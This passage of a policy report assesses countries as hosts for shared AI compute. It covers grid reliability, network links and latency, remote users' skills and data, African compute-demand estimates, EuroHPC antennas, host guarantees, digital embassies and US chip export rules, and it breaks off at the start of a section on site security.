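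Outage records also need careful interpretation. The Tony Blair Institute counts an average of 87 blackouts a year in sub-Saharan African countries and one in North America, but the count leaves out duration. If each of the 87 blackouts lasted an hour, the power would be off for about 1% of the year; at four hours each, it would be about 4%. A large data centre also usually connects to high-voltage lines, so it avoids many of the faults that cut power to a neighbourhood. Records can also be out of date. South Africa was notorious for scheduled power cuts until a surge in private generation helped to end them, according to Semafor's *Africa's data center growth needs power sector overhaul*.

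The harm from a power outage depends on the job. Developers regularly save a copy of a model during training, so after an outage they lose the work since the last copy plus the time to restart. A service with live users goes offline during the outage. Batteries and generators can keep both running, but a host that needs them 87 times a year has to budget for the fuel.

Whether a country can host shared compute may depend mainly on how soon the site can be connected to the grid. Developers have built the largest AI sites in two years or less, but the reported wait for a connection in Britain is eight to ten years. Spare capacity can also disappear during the wait. Baker McKenzie's *The megawatt and the token* (2026) reports that electricity use by AI data centres rose by roughly 50% in 2025. A signed connection agreement with a date and a number of megawatts is therefore much better evidence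 than a national forecast of surplus power.

Some developers would rather not wait for a grid connection. allAfrica reports a proposal to put modular data centres beside power plants instead of waiting ten years for a grid upgrade, and Karuma follows the same approach. The host then depends on one plant and may face political opposition if its neighbours get no benefit. Tony Blair Institute's *Powering AI in the Global South* (2024) warns that power projects built for data centres generally make no provision for supplying other consumers, and describes protests over data centres' use of local resources in Uruguay and the Mexican state of Querétaro. Data centres could also help expand the supply for others. Energy for Growth Hub's *Can AI Demand Generate Power for Africa?* (2025) asks whether big technology companies could become the dependable large customers that African power systems need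 to finance new plants. For other consumers to benefit, a contract would have to share the new supply, and an assessor can ask to see that contract.

### Cables, exchange points and delay

Most assessments use four network measures. International bandwidth is the total capacity of the links that cross a country's borders. The number of independent cables shows how many links could fail without cutting the country off. Two submarine cables that land on the same beach and share a duct inland should count as one, because a single digger or saboteur could cut both. Internet exchange points are places where networks exchange traffic directly. Latency is delay, usually the time a signal takes to reach a distant computer and come back.

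Their importance depends on what the compute is for.

| Measure | Training a model | Serving users | Moving data |
|---|---|---|---|
| International bandwidth | Minor once the data are on site | Moderate; high for video | Decisive |
| Independent cables | Minor; the job can run on through a cut | High | Moderate; a cut delays the transfer |
| Exchange points | Negligible | High for users nearby | Moderate; they can shorten the route |
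| Latency | Negligible between user and cluster, critical inside the cluster | High for live speech and robotics, low for text | Moderate; it slows badly configured transfers |

A cable count alone is a poor measure of readiness to host compute, as Africa shows. The continent has 60 submarine cables and 1.4 million kilometres of fibre on land, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global 'compute' gap*. About 700 million Africans use broadband, but a speaker quoted in THISDAY's *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute* (2026) put the continent's share of world AI compute at roughly 0.2%. According to the World Bank, much of the submarine capacity is wasted because too few lines carry the data inland. Checking the inland connection is therefore most important for a host far from the coast, such as one 500 kilometres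 away.

Indirect routing can undo the benefit of using a nearby cluster. Manouan and colleagues report that nearly half the traffic between African countries passes through exchange points outside Africa. A Ghanaian university using a Kenyan cluster might therefore send its data through Europe, where a fault could interrupt the service even though its host and users are both in Africa. They also cite a study of latency to Amazon and Microsoft cloud regions. The median round trip from Africa took 74 to 84 milliseconds, compared with the 12 to 15 typical in Europe and North America.

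People disagree about whether a delay of 80 milliseconds matters. At a panel in February 2026, summarised in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026), Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance argued that delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds make it impractical for India and Indonesia to share compute. This is a good argument against splitting one ordinary training job between the two countries, but it is much weaker for a researcher in Jakarta who sends a job to an Indian cluster and collects the results a week later. Even a chatbot's users would barely notice the delay, since the model takes far longer to write its answer.

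### Moving one petabyte

Bandwidth matters most when a remote user has to send a large dataset to the host. At 10 gigabits a second, sending one petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. At 100 gigabits a second it takes about 22 hours, and at 1 gigabit a second about three months.

All three figures assume that the transfer has the connection to itself and runs at full speed throughout, which is rare. Other users share the link, and disks at either end may be slower than the cable. Latency also slows transfers. With a round trip of 80 milliseconds, a 10-gigabit connection must have 100 megabytes in transit to run at full speed. A computer that waits for confirmation after every 4 megabytes would reach only 0.4 gigabits a second, and the petabyte would take about 230 days. Larger buffers or many parallel streams can fix this, but someone at the user's end has to set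 them up.

Most jobs involve less than a petabyte of data. The 10 trillion word fragments used to train South Korea's A.X K1 would occupy about 40 terabytes at four bytes each, and transferring them at 10 gigabits a second would take about nine hours. Downloading a finished model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take about 13 minutes at the same speed. Petabyte datasets come from video, satellite images and genomes, so a health or climate project can need a far faster connection than a language project at the same university. The national average household broadband speed measures neither connection. The assessor should ask for a timed transfer of a few terabytes from the user's own building to the proposed host.

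### What a remote user needs at home

The World Bank groups the foundations of AI into "four Cs": connectivity, compute, context (mainly locally relevant data) and competency (skills). It finds that compute is the most widely traded of the four. A remote user can therefore import compute but has to find most of the other three in their own country.

Researchers usually connect through a national research and education network, a dedicated network that links universities and laboratories to each other and to similar networks abroad. Korir, Mwangi and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa*, surveyed African research institutions in March and April 2026 and found connectivity among the weakest areas, despite considerable investment in these networks. They suspect the problem is inside the institutions, in old wiring plans, firewalls,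 and rules for allocating bandwidth. A country could therefore have an excellent national network but no laboratory able to use it properly.

The survey's headline figure is a readiness of 40.1%, or 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 3. It is based on only 67 usable replies, and the institutions rated themselves. Two other problems are more serious for judging remote users. First, local computing hardware carries the most weight, and an institution with neither a cluster nor GPUs (most AI chips are GPUs) cannot rise above the bottom tier, even though remote access is meant for exactly these institutions. Second, to stop one or two replies from deciding a country's score, Korir and colleagues add the equivalent of five replies at the continental average. The 67 institutions are spread across 28 countries, so the average country has between two and three real replies, and about two-thirds of its score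 comes from the continental average rather than its own institutions.

Staff skills are harder to assess than cabling. Many of the surveyed institutions lack people who have managed GPU clusters or trained models across several machines. The World Bank reports that cloud credits, free computing time that providers give to researchers and start-ups, often go unused in developing countries because nobody knows how to set up the work.

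The usual indicators of skill are too general to detect this. An African talent index by the Nairobi firm Qhala, which Manouan and colleagues cite, uses school completion, university degrees, the number of institutions that teach AI and the density of software developers. North Africa scores highest, at 38.2 out of 100, and Central Africa lowest, at 19.4. GSMA's *AI Talent in Africa* looks at job advertisements, research papers and code repositories in 48 countries. Such figures help a ministry plan its courses, but an assessor would learn more from the largest job that local staff have run, how many chips it used, how they recovered when it failed, and what share of their last allocation of computing time they used.

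Payment is an important obstacle because cloud companies generally expect an international bank card and charge in dollars. Manouan and colleagues report that only 4.2% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021, and that cloud platforms barely support the mobile payments people use instead. A sharing arrangement could avoid this problem by letting governments pay centrally.

Usable data is the least measured part of readiness. Martin Tisné, who founded the public-interest organisation Current AI, told the February panel that countries need data in their own languages to build anything their people care about. Digitised, well-documented data is much more useful here than paper archives or scattered files. It must also be legal to transfer the data to the host. A list of a country's ten most important datasets, with the size, format and owner of each, would be more informative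 than a national score for "data readiness".

### The African demand estimate

Governments often ask for chips without saying how many they could use. At the same panel, Shikoh Gitau, who heads Qhala, put Africa's need at 2.5 million GPU-hours a year for training and research, of which the continent has about 5%. One GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.

The estimate comes from what Gitau calls a compute demand index. Nigeria ranks first because it has about 110 million internet users and strong online commerce and financial services. It does less well on a second index, which rates whether a country could run a computing facility, considering power, talent and governance. Gitau described these inputs to the panel but not the formula that turns them into hours, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate.

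The estimate of 2.5 million GPU-hours is also small. A year has 8,760 hours, so 285 chips running continuously would supply it, and the 10,000-chip cluster would supply it in ten and a half days. Gitau also suggested, as an illustration, that Burundi might need 50 MW. At the power per chip calculated above, 50 MW would run about 17,000 GB200s and supply 150 million GPU-hours a year. That is 60 times the estimate for all of Africa, so the two figures can't both describe present need.

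The 5% figure is also doubtful. According to CIO Africa's *Inside Africa's push to bring the AI era home*, the company Cassava has received about 3,000 Nvidia GPUs in South Africa. At full use, these would provide 26 million GPU-hours a year, ten times the stated need. Perhaps the 5% covers only compute that researchers can afford, or dates from before those chips arrived.

A different 5% figure had been circulating since 2024. Tsado and Lee (2024), in *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power*, analysed 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African network for AI practitioners. One percent had GPUs at work, another 4% paid for them in the cloud, and the rest used ordinary laptops or a free Google service. Tsado and Miller (2025), in *Africa's AI moment*, then cited this figure alongside an unmet demand of 7 million GPU-hours over three years, close to Gitau's 7.5 million.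 The 5% may well have changed from a share of people to a share of hours as the figures passed from one presentation to the next.

Interests matter here too, because the article by Tsado and Miller promotes the Africa Green Compute Coalition. Consultancy.africa's *Infrastructure and investment gap a major hurdle to Africa's AI revolution* (2026) notes that Miller co-founded Axum, an advisory firm that helped to set up the coalition. Still, an estimate in GPU-hours is more useful than a request for "more GPUs", because a host can compare it with what it has to offer. A better estimate would list actual projects, the hours each needs and the most its owners would pay for them. Renting an H100 in Africa cost about $13.55 an hour in May 2026, compared with a world average of $7.32, according to figures in allAfrica. The 2.5 million hours would cost $34 million at the African price and $18 million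 at the world average.

### AI Factory Antennas

Europe has the most developed scheme for countries that want to use shared supercomputers without hosting one. Its AI Factories combine a EuroHPC supercomputer suited to AI with support staff and services for companies and researchers. An AI Factory Antenna is a national office linked to an AI Factory. *EuroHPC AI Factories* (Axner, 2026) describes the aim as building a network across the EU without putting a new supercomputer in every country.

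Under the terms in EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Launches AI Factories Antennas Call* (2025), an antenna signs a memorandum of understanding with its AI Factory and gives national users secure remote access to the factory's machine. It can also run a small local system for testing and fine-tuning models. The EU pays up to half the costs, to a maximum of €5 million.

In October 2025 EuroHPC selected 13 AI Factory Antennas. The European Commission's *EU announces AI Factories Antennas across Member States and partner countries* (2025) lists seven EU members (Belgium, Cyprus, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Malta and Slovakia) and six partners (Iceland, Moldova, North Macedonia, Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom). The EU is contributing around €55 million and the participating states are matching it, according to AIwire's *EuroHPC JU Selects AI Factory Antennas to Broaden AI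 Factories Initiative* (2025). The combined funding averages about €8.5 million per antenna. Pelegrin (2026) reports that the network had 19 AI Factories and 13 antennas by June 2026.

As the list shows, rich countries also use compute remotely. Switzerland had the world's sixth-fastest supercomputer in 2024 and still joined as an antenna. Ireland has restricted new data-centre connections to its grid, and using a machine abroad avoids that constraint.

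The scheme suits remote users well because the money goes largely into people and services. Its weakness is that neither the call nor the Commission's announcement guarantees an antenna a fixed number of GPU-hours, so a country could have a well-staffed office and still wait a long time to use the machine. Anyone assessing an antenna should check whether its memorandum includes an allocation, and later how many hours its users received.

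### Building locally or buying access

African governments and their advisers disagree about whether to copy this model or host the chips domestically. Tsado and Lee, who argue for local chips, estimate that a donor spending $1 million on cloud credits could support ten start-ups for two years, each using an A100 for five hours a day. They estimate that the same money spent on subsidised local chips would support 15 start-ups for at least five years, each with ten hours a day, or 7.5 times as many hours in total.

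The cloud cost in this comparison looks too high. It assumes $5,000 a month for about 150 hours, or $33 an hour, which may be the price of a server with several chips. At the African H100 price of $13.55 an hour, the advantage of local chips falls to about three times, which is still large. Tsado and Lee add that recipients use up their credits within months, that African researchers often have to wait for American users to finish before they can use newer chips, and that nobody learns to run a cluster by renting one. Tsado's organisation, Alliance4ai, works on local installations, so it has a stake in the answer, but the point about learning to run a cluster is hard to dispute.

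The case against building more compute is mostly that machines sit idle. Tisné warned the panel about "white elephant" data centres that run far below capacity. Gitau, who argued for more compute, recalled working on projects that bought computers which nobody had switched on three years later. Tech Economy reports that only about a third of built data-centre capacity outside South Africa is in full use, compared with 74% in South Africa. Those figures cover data centres of all kinds, and the operators say they build for demand 10 to 20 years ahead. Buying AI chips that far ahead would waste the investment, because they become outdated within a few years.

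Whether owning chips is cheaper than renting them depends heavily on how much they are used, as a rough calculation shows. SemiAnalysis puts the full capital cost of a 72-chip GB200 rack at about $3.9 million for a large cloud company. Four racks would cost $15.6 million and could supply Gitau's 2.5 million hours a year. Over five years of constant use, the hardware costs about $1.24 per GPU-hour. If the chips are busy only a sixth of the time, each hour of use costs as much as renting an H100 at the world average price, even before paying for electricity, a building, staff or loans. African buyers would probably also pay more than a large cloud company does. However, GB200s are faster than H100s, which favours owning. On these numbers, a country with steady demand should seriously consider owning some chips, while one that is guessing at its demand should rent first.

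Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, raised a broader objection at the panel, asking whether a developing country should put compute ahead of electricity for its own people. The World Bank suggests national facilities for large or advanced countries, shared regional ones for small countries with good digital infrastructure, and broadband first for those without it. The Tony Blair Institute likewise tells the least equipped countries to seek shared compute, preferably through more advanced neighbours, because they lack the diplomatic weight to secure it from richer states.

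A country can keep some compute at home and send its largest jobs abroad. UNDP's *Africa's AI Moment* describes small local computing nodes where start-ups and universities can train and test models without relying on expensive foreign clouds, and European antennas may keep a modest machine of their own. A few racks would give local engineers equipment to learn on and show how much compute people really use. They would also keep some work going if a foreign host cut off access, a risk that better cables and more training cannot remove.

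## Checking the legal and political guarantees a host can give

A country that runs its largest computing jobs abroad depends on promises from the host government, the company that operates the site, and the government that controls exports of the chips. An assessor has to find out what each of them has legally committed to, and how it has behaved when similar commitments became inconvenient.

### Five guarantees

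Foreign users need access that nobody can cut off and protection against seizure of the equipment or forced disclosure of their data. They also need contracts that survive a change of government, a fair way to settle disputes, and chips that suppliers may lawfully deliver.

| Guarantee | What to read | What to look up |
|---|---|---|
| Access continues | Reserved hours; notice periods; who has priority when capacity is short; the host's emergency-powers law | Internet shutdowns, export bans and requisitions in past crises |
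| No seizure or forced disclosure | Treaty or statute on immunity; search, surveillance and insolvency law; who holds the encryption keys | Court orders against data centres; official requests for data, and how often operators refused them |
| Stable contracts | Power contract, lease and tax terms; clauses on changes in the law | Retroactive changes to energy, mining or telecoms contracts |
| Fair settlement of disputes | Governing law; arbitration clause; waiver of state immunity | Whether the state paid when it lost, and how long that took |
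| Lawful delivery of chips | Export licences, with their conditions and expiry dates; ownership of the site; list of users | Smuggling cases; waiting times for earlier licences; cooperation with the exporting country |

The host's emergency-powers law is a good first check, because a contract between a user and an operator cannot override it. Suppose a host promises a partner 2,000 chips at all times, but its law lets a minister take over computing capacity in a national emergency. The partner's access then depends on what the minister considers an emergency. A treaty gives better protection, since ratified treaties rank above ordinary statutes in many countries and breaking one harms diplomatic relations.

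Arbitration lets a user take a claim to a neutral tribunal instead of the host's courts. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitration awards. State property is often immune from seizure, however, so the contract needs an explicit waiver. Even then the money may take years to arrive, and a research institute that has lost its cluster needs another one within weeks. A recent copy of its data and models in another country would help more, provided the institute has tested that it can restart a job from that copy.

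### The World Bank's trade model

Weak guarantees also have an economic cost, which *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) tries to estimate with a trade model of compute covering 85 countries. The paper, published in July 2026 by a World Bank economist, examines whether energy-rich developing countries could turn cheap electricity into exports of computing.

The model first calculates what a unit of compute costs to produce in each country, given the prices of hardware, electricity and data-centre buildings. Lokshin corrects the electricity prices for subsidies, because a subsidised price hides a cost that the state still pays. The model then adds two costs of selling abroad. Delay raises the cost of running finished models for distant users, though not the cost of training. A "sovereignty premium" represents how much a particular buyer distrusts a particular host. Leaving out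 limits on capacity, a buyer imports compute only if

host's production cost × (1 + delay cost) × (1 + premium) < cost of producing it at home.

Lokshin finds that production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries, because hardware makes up about 90% of the unit cost and has roughly the same price everywhere. If a host can produce for $100 what costs the buyer $115 at home, a premium of 10% still leaves the host cheaper, at $110. A premium of 20% raises its price to $120, so the buyer produces at home instead. Even free electricity would lower the host's cost by less than 10%.

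At unsubsidised prices, several developing countries are among the cheapest producers of compute. Once Lokshin adds the premium for distrust among buyers in OECD countries, these producers lose nearly all their potential exports. Lokshin concludes that "institutional credibility" limits exports more than the price of power does. The term covers enforceable data rules, stable regulation, credible power contracts, access to finance, and political alignment with the buyers, which a parliament can't legislate the way it can pass a data law in a year or two.

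Expensive finance makes things worse. Lokshin calculates that if a local operator's cost of capital (the average return its lenders and shareholders demand) is ten percentage points higher than a large Western cloud company's, each GPU-hour costs about $0.29 more. That is about four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers, which implies a difference of around seven cents. It would also add 23% to the earlier rough estimate of $1.24 per GPU-hour for GB200 hardware, an increase larger than the entire spread in production costs. Loan guarantees from a development bank might narrow this gap even if buyers' trust stayed the same.

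In the paper's cost ranking, Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer of the 85, but it has almost no foreign investment in data centres and only 5 MW of data-centre capacity. That would run about 1,700 GB200s at the power needs worked out earlier. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most data-centre investment among developing economies, although they are in the middle of the ranking.

### How far to trust the trust premium

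The narrow spread in costs is a more robust result than the near-disappearance of exports, because it follows from hardware's share of the total cost. The drop in exports depends on the size of the premium. With a cost spread of 12–20%, a 3% premium would leave many trades profitable, while a 25% premium would rule out almost all of them regardless of the rest of the model.

Lokshin's *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) lists the data behind the model. The datasets include measurements such as temperatures and the network delay between pairs of countries, but none measures trust between countries. There is no survey of buyers, no record of what customers have paid to avoid a particular host and no index of diplomatic alignment. The nearest substitutes are percentile ranks for the rule of law and regulatory quality, which describe each country on its own.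 The premium therefore appears to rest mainly on judgement about how much distrust raises a price.

Other inputs are judgements too. The figures for installed megawatts are estimates based on industry reports. The index of grid reliability combines a governance rank, a grid score that Lokshin assigned, and an adjustment for sanctions. A country with weak courts can therefore look as if it has a weak grid, and if the premium also reflects governance, the model counts weak governance against it twice.

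World Bank analysts reran the calculations and got the published results, which rules out arithmetic errors but doesn't test the assumptions. A full run takes nine minutes, so a finance ministry could easily try several premiums and find the level at which its own exports disappear, which would be more informative than the single published result.

The contrast between Kyrgyzstan and the three larger countries has other possible explanations. India and Brazil have huge home markets, so much of the investment there may serve domestic users rather than foreign ones. Malaysia is next door to Singapore, which at one point suspended construction of new data centres. Kyrgyzstan is also among the countries that need an American licence to receive advanced chips, and electricity discounts can't make up for being refused one.

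A second World Bank study, *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure* (Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, 2026), finds that institutions, policy and risk interact with cost advantages to determine where cloud services locate. *Data as a Commodity*, a World Bank blog post about the study, describes countries with cheap energy or growing demand but little investment as having a "latent" advantage. It recommends political stability as one of several remedies, along with reliable energy, fibre, clearer regulation and training.

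Kazakhstan may soon test whether foreign customers trust a host's guarantees. Albeu's *Gara e Azisë Qendrore për Inteligjencën Artificiale*, a news report in Albanian, describes Data Center Valley, a project whose first phase has an announced cost of $10 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, suggested in October 2026 that it could start at 1,000 MW and sell computing to Europe. Marat Beksultanov, who runs a satellite-data company, objects that the Kazakh government is paying for most of it without a commitment from any customer. He also expects European companies to avoid the site because it is beside a coal plant and many of them must report the carbon footprint of the cloud services they buy. If customers do stay away, the coal plant may be as much of a reason as distrust of the guarantees.

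State money could spare the project the high cost of private finance, but it can't bring in customers. An assessor should ask for signed purchase agreements, because foreign buyers who have committed money have already judged the host's guarantees for themselves.

### Digital embassies

Some governments have tried to create trust through digital embassies, which legally keep a guest country's data and computing jobs under the guest's own law. Estonia pioneered the idea after large cyberattacks in 2007 showed how much it depended on its digital services. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep government data and essential registries in a protected facility there. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

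The Estonian agreement gives the premises protections much like those of a diplomatic mission. Luxembourg's authorities may not enter or search them without Estonia's consent. This protects well against seizure and disclosure by Luxembourg. But Estonia wanted a backup that would survive an attack at home, which takes only ordinary servers and a modest amount of power. It is much harder to say whether a host would grant the same immunity to a 30 MW cluster that trains models for several countries, some of them perhaps its rivals.

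Bahrain instead uses a statute that lets foreign jurisdictions apply their own laws to designated cloud environments, with approval case by case. The World Economic Forum considers this quicker to set up than a treaty. It is also easier to undo, because Bahrain can repeal the statute on its own, whereas Luxembourg would have to break or renegotiate an agreement with another state.

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law goes further by covering computing as well as storage. It proposes three kinds of hub. A private hub is a dedicated site that operates exclusively under the guest country's law. In an extended hub, an operator or its customers may run jobs under a guest country's law. A virtual hub is a shared environment where foreign jobs stay under a foreign state's legal authority. The law was still a draft in May 2026, so it is evidence of what the Saudi government intends but not yet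 a guarantee that a user could enforce.

The World Economic Forum wrote its framework with the consultancy Bain & Company to give such negotiations a common starting point. Its five parts cover political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operating rules. The framework is voluntary and sets no minimum scores, but several of its provisions are specific enough to check.

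- The agreement should define when the host or a third party may ask for access to data, and the operator should log every request. A joint commission of the two countries could review the logs.
- The guest should be able to encrypt its data without giving a key to any intermediary. A host that has no key cannot hand over readable data, even under a court order.
- Time-limited protections should stop a surge in the host's own demand from crowding out its guests.
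- The parties should keep a written exit plan and rehearse it by moving jobs to another site.

Encryption protects stored data better than data in use for AI work, because a chip ordinarily has to decrypt data before computing with them. The framework therefore also recommends confidential computing, in which the hardware hides data from the operator while the chip is using them. The rehearsals are the easiest item to verify, because each one produces a record of its date, its duration and what failed. The World Economic Forum warns that poor monitoring can defeat protections that are strong on paper.

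An embassy agreement binds only the two governments that sign it. If an American company operates the site, the US government may be able to demand the data under the CLOUD Act of 2018, which covers data that American providers control anywhere in the world. The assessor therefore needs a list of every government with authority over the operator, the owner or the chip supplier.

### How EuroHPC chooses and binds its hosts

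A digital embassy needs two countries to agree, whereas EuroHPC needed many governments to agree on where to put machines they would fund together. In 2019 it chose eight sites for its first supercomputers. Finland, Italy and Spain got large machines, and Bulgaria, Czechia, Luxembourg, Portugal and Slovenia got smaller ones. The range of sizes let countries with little experience start with a machine they could manage.

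Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 contains the rules for choosing a host. Supercomputing centres respond to a published call, and EuroHPC's governing board selects among them. Its criteria include:

- whether the proposal meets the technical specification in the call
- the cost of buying and running the machine over its lifetime, with a method for verifying the running costs
- the applicant's experience with similar systems
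- the quality and security of the building and its IT, and its network links to the rest of the EU
- the ability to deliver an agreed level of service
- written proof that the state behind the applicant will pay the costs that the EU does not cover

A 2024 amendment added criteria for AI machines, such as a fast link to an established data centre and plans to support start-ups and researchers. Most of the original criteria concern the building and the people who run it. The main political test is written proof of funding, which other schemes could easily require too. A finance ministry that signs such a letter has to find the money, so the letter is stronger evidence of commitment than a minister's announcement of an "AI hub" at a summit.

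The chosen centre signs a hosting agreement before EuroHPC starts buying the machine, so it accepts its obligations before it receives anything. The agreement covers liability, quality of service, access for the EU's users and how the centre accounts for computing time. The centre must also submit an audit report and data on the use of access time every year, so partners can compare the hours they were promised with the hours they received.

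The EU's share of computing time corresponds to its share of the costs. At LUMI, the Finnish machine, EuroHPC allocates half of the capacity, and the consortium of countries that paid for the other half divides that half by contribution. The consortium includes Norway and Switzerland, which are outside the EU and could not have hosted the machine because the rules allow only member states to host.

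EU law governs EuroHPC's hosting agreement, with the host country's law filling any gaps, and the EU's Court of Justice has jurisdiction over disputes. EuroHPC owns the machine or a share in it, so a government that seized the machine would be taking EU property. These terms on access and disputes are about as strong as a multilateral scheme is likely to get.

The legal guarantees an EU host can give are hard to copy elsewhere. A group of African or Southeast Asian countries could adopt the EU's selection criteria and yearly audit almost unchanged, but it has no court with the EU Court of Justice's long record of ruling against governments. The group would have to rely on arbitration and on the threat of placing the next machine elsewhere. Even within the EU, a hosting agreement cannot oblige the United States to approve the export of the chips.

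### American export conditions for data centres abroad

Nvidia's advanced chips remain under US export law even after a foreign company has built them into a server. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the export licences. Its conditions for foreign data centres have changed several times since 2024.

In October 2024 BIS created the Data Center Validated End User status. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* describes it as a way to get chips quickly and reliably to trusted, pre-approved users. A data centre was vetted once, and exporters could then ship to it under a general authorisation instead of many individual licences. The host government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe and secure, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

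CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* reproduces the vetting rules as they stood in August 2026. Applicants needed a record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards, obeying American export law and respecting human rights, or a credible plan to do so. An assessor could sensibly ask any operator about these points, though a "credible plan" is a low bar for a site that does not yet exist.

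The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 then split the status in two, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. "Universal" status let companies from the United States and certain partner countries build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation, and "national" status let other companies build in specified locations. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the rule and Data Center Validated End User status on 19 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The older, general Validated End User programme still exists.

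A host that had planned around the data-centre status thus had about two years before that status disappeared. In August 2025 BIS also ended the status that let several foreign-owned chip factories in China import American equipment without licences, and gave them 120 days to obtain licences. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) records that the agency intended to license the existing factories but not any expansion or upgrade. A shared cluster treated the same way could keep running but would be obsolete within a few years.

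The November rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government sees a high risk that chips sent there will be diverted. Shipments to about 40 countries already needed one, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). BIS will decide case by case and consider how well each country controls its own exports and cooperates on enforcement. Malaysia and Brazil are two of the three countries that Lokshin found most attractive to investors, so investors and the US government evidently judge trustworthiness differently.

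Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement in all five countries if the exporter files monthly reports. A regional facility in Malaysia, for example, could therefore receive chips without a licence if an American cloud company owned it. The participating governments would have more control over the chips if they owned the facility themselves, but they would then need a US licence to receive them.

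The second restriction concerns who uses the chips, and it applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a company from China, or from another country under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s, which would need roughly 1.4 MW at the ratio used earlier. BIS adds up capacity across linked data centres that function as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between them. It also applies the limit to companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in an embargoed country.

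China is the main target, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists others, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan, Zimbabwe, Cambodia and Myanmar, so the rules also affect regional sharing. If Kenya hosted 5,000 H100s for its neighbours and a Congolese company used 1,000 of them, the arrangement would need an American licence even though no Chinese company was involved.

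The restriction also applies to chips already installed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a change in a data centre's customers can trigger a new licence requirement, whether or not its current owner took part in the original purchase. Sites that already served such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. A sharing agreement therefore needs a clause on what happens when a new member joins or a Chinese investor buys one of its users.

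Operators must also know their customers well enough to satisfy suppliers. If a data centre cannot or will not explain who owns its users, the supplier must presume a prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt. An assessor can test this by asking the operator for ownership records on its ten largest customers. The United States has also threatened import restrictions against countries whose governments tolerate evasion.

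The rule might not survive in its present form. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and its legal authority is questionable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing power as a service was not subject to its regulations, and that it had supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access. It is hard to see why BIS wanted the bill if it already had those powers. A court could decide that it did not have them, but a host can hardly plan a cluster around that possibility.

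The United Arab Emirates shows how a government can win better terms. On 10 July 2026 BIS approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive AI chips without licences. It also moved the country into a more favoured group for other sensitive goods, citing the country's status as a major defence partner and its support for American operations, including Operation Epic Fury. The Emirates had promised to match its investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. Miller & Chevalier (2026) describe a wider shift towards using export controls as a tool of US foreign policy. Few countries can offer a comparable military partnership or that much money, and political changes could end such favourable terms.

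### What rule-of-law scores miss

Many assessments reduce all of this to a governance score, usually from the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which Lokshin also uses. The World Bank compiles these indicators from surveys and expert ratings. The rule-of-law indicator measures perceptions of contract enforcement, property rights, the police and the courts, as well as the likelihood of crime and violence. It is free and covers most of the world, so it works reasonably well as a first filter.

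A rule-of-law rating would have been a very poor measure of chip access in 2026. Singapore ranks near the top of the world for the rule of law, and in November it joined the list of countries that need a licence even though its courts had not deteriorated. The Emirates rank well below Singapore but had received their exemption four months earlier. The US government was worried about where chips went after they arrived, which a rating of courts and police does not measure.

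Good courts can also work against a foreign user. When a country's law allows the authorities to demand data, efficient and honest judges will enforce the demand. The user's protection then depends on what the surveillance and disclosure laws permit, so two countries with identical scores can offer very different protection.

A score also describes the country as a whole, whereas special rules may apply to a foreign user. The treaty between Estonia and Luxembourg protects one facility, and Bahrain's statute covers only designated cloud environments. Such rules can make a site safer than the national score suggests. If they are untested, however, the user cannot predict from the score or the rules how a judge would rule.

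Spain's record shows why a host's past conduct in the relevant industry should be checked separately from its rule-of-law ranking. Spain scores respectably on the rule of law, but in the early 2010s it cut payments it had promised to investors in renewable energy. It then lost a series of arbitrations and has resisted paying most of the awards, partly by arguing that EU law forbids payment. Someone negotiating a 15-year power contract for a cluster would want to know this history, which a percentile rank does not show.

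The ranks are also relative, so a country can fall because others improved, even if its own laws stayed the same. They give each host a single value, although how far a host can be trusted depends on the user. An American company, a Chinese university and a Kenyan ministry would have different reasons to worry about the same data centre in Abu Dhabi. With a shortlist of three or four hosts, an assessor can read the emergency law, the hosting agreement and the export licences with a specific user in mind.

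## Checking the security of sites and of the country

Even if a host government keeps all its agreements, a thief can copy users' work or a drone can hit the building. A shared site needs to protect model weights, users' data, chips, and continuity of service. An assessor should check the protection of each one separately, because a measure that protects one may do nothing for another or even make it less safe.

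### Four things to protect

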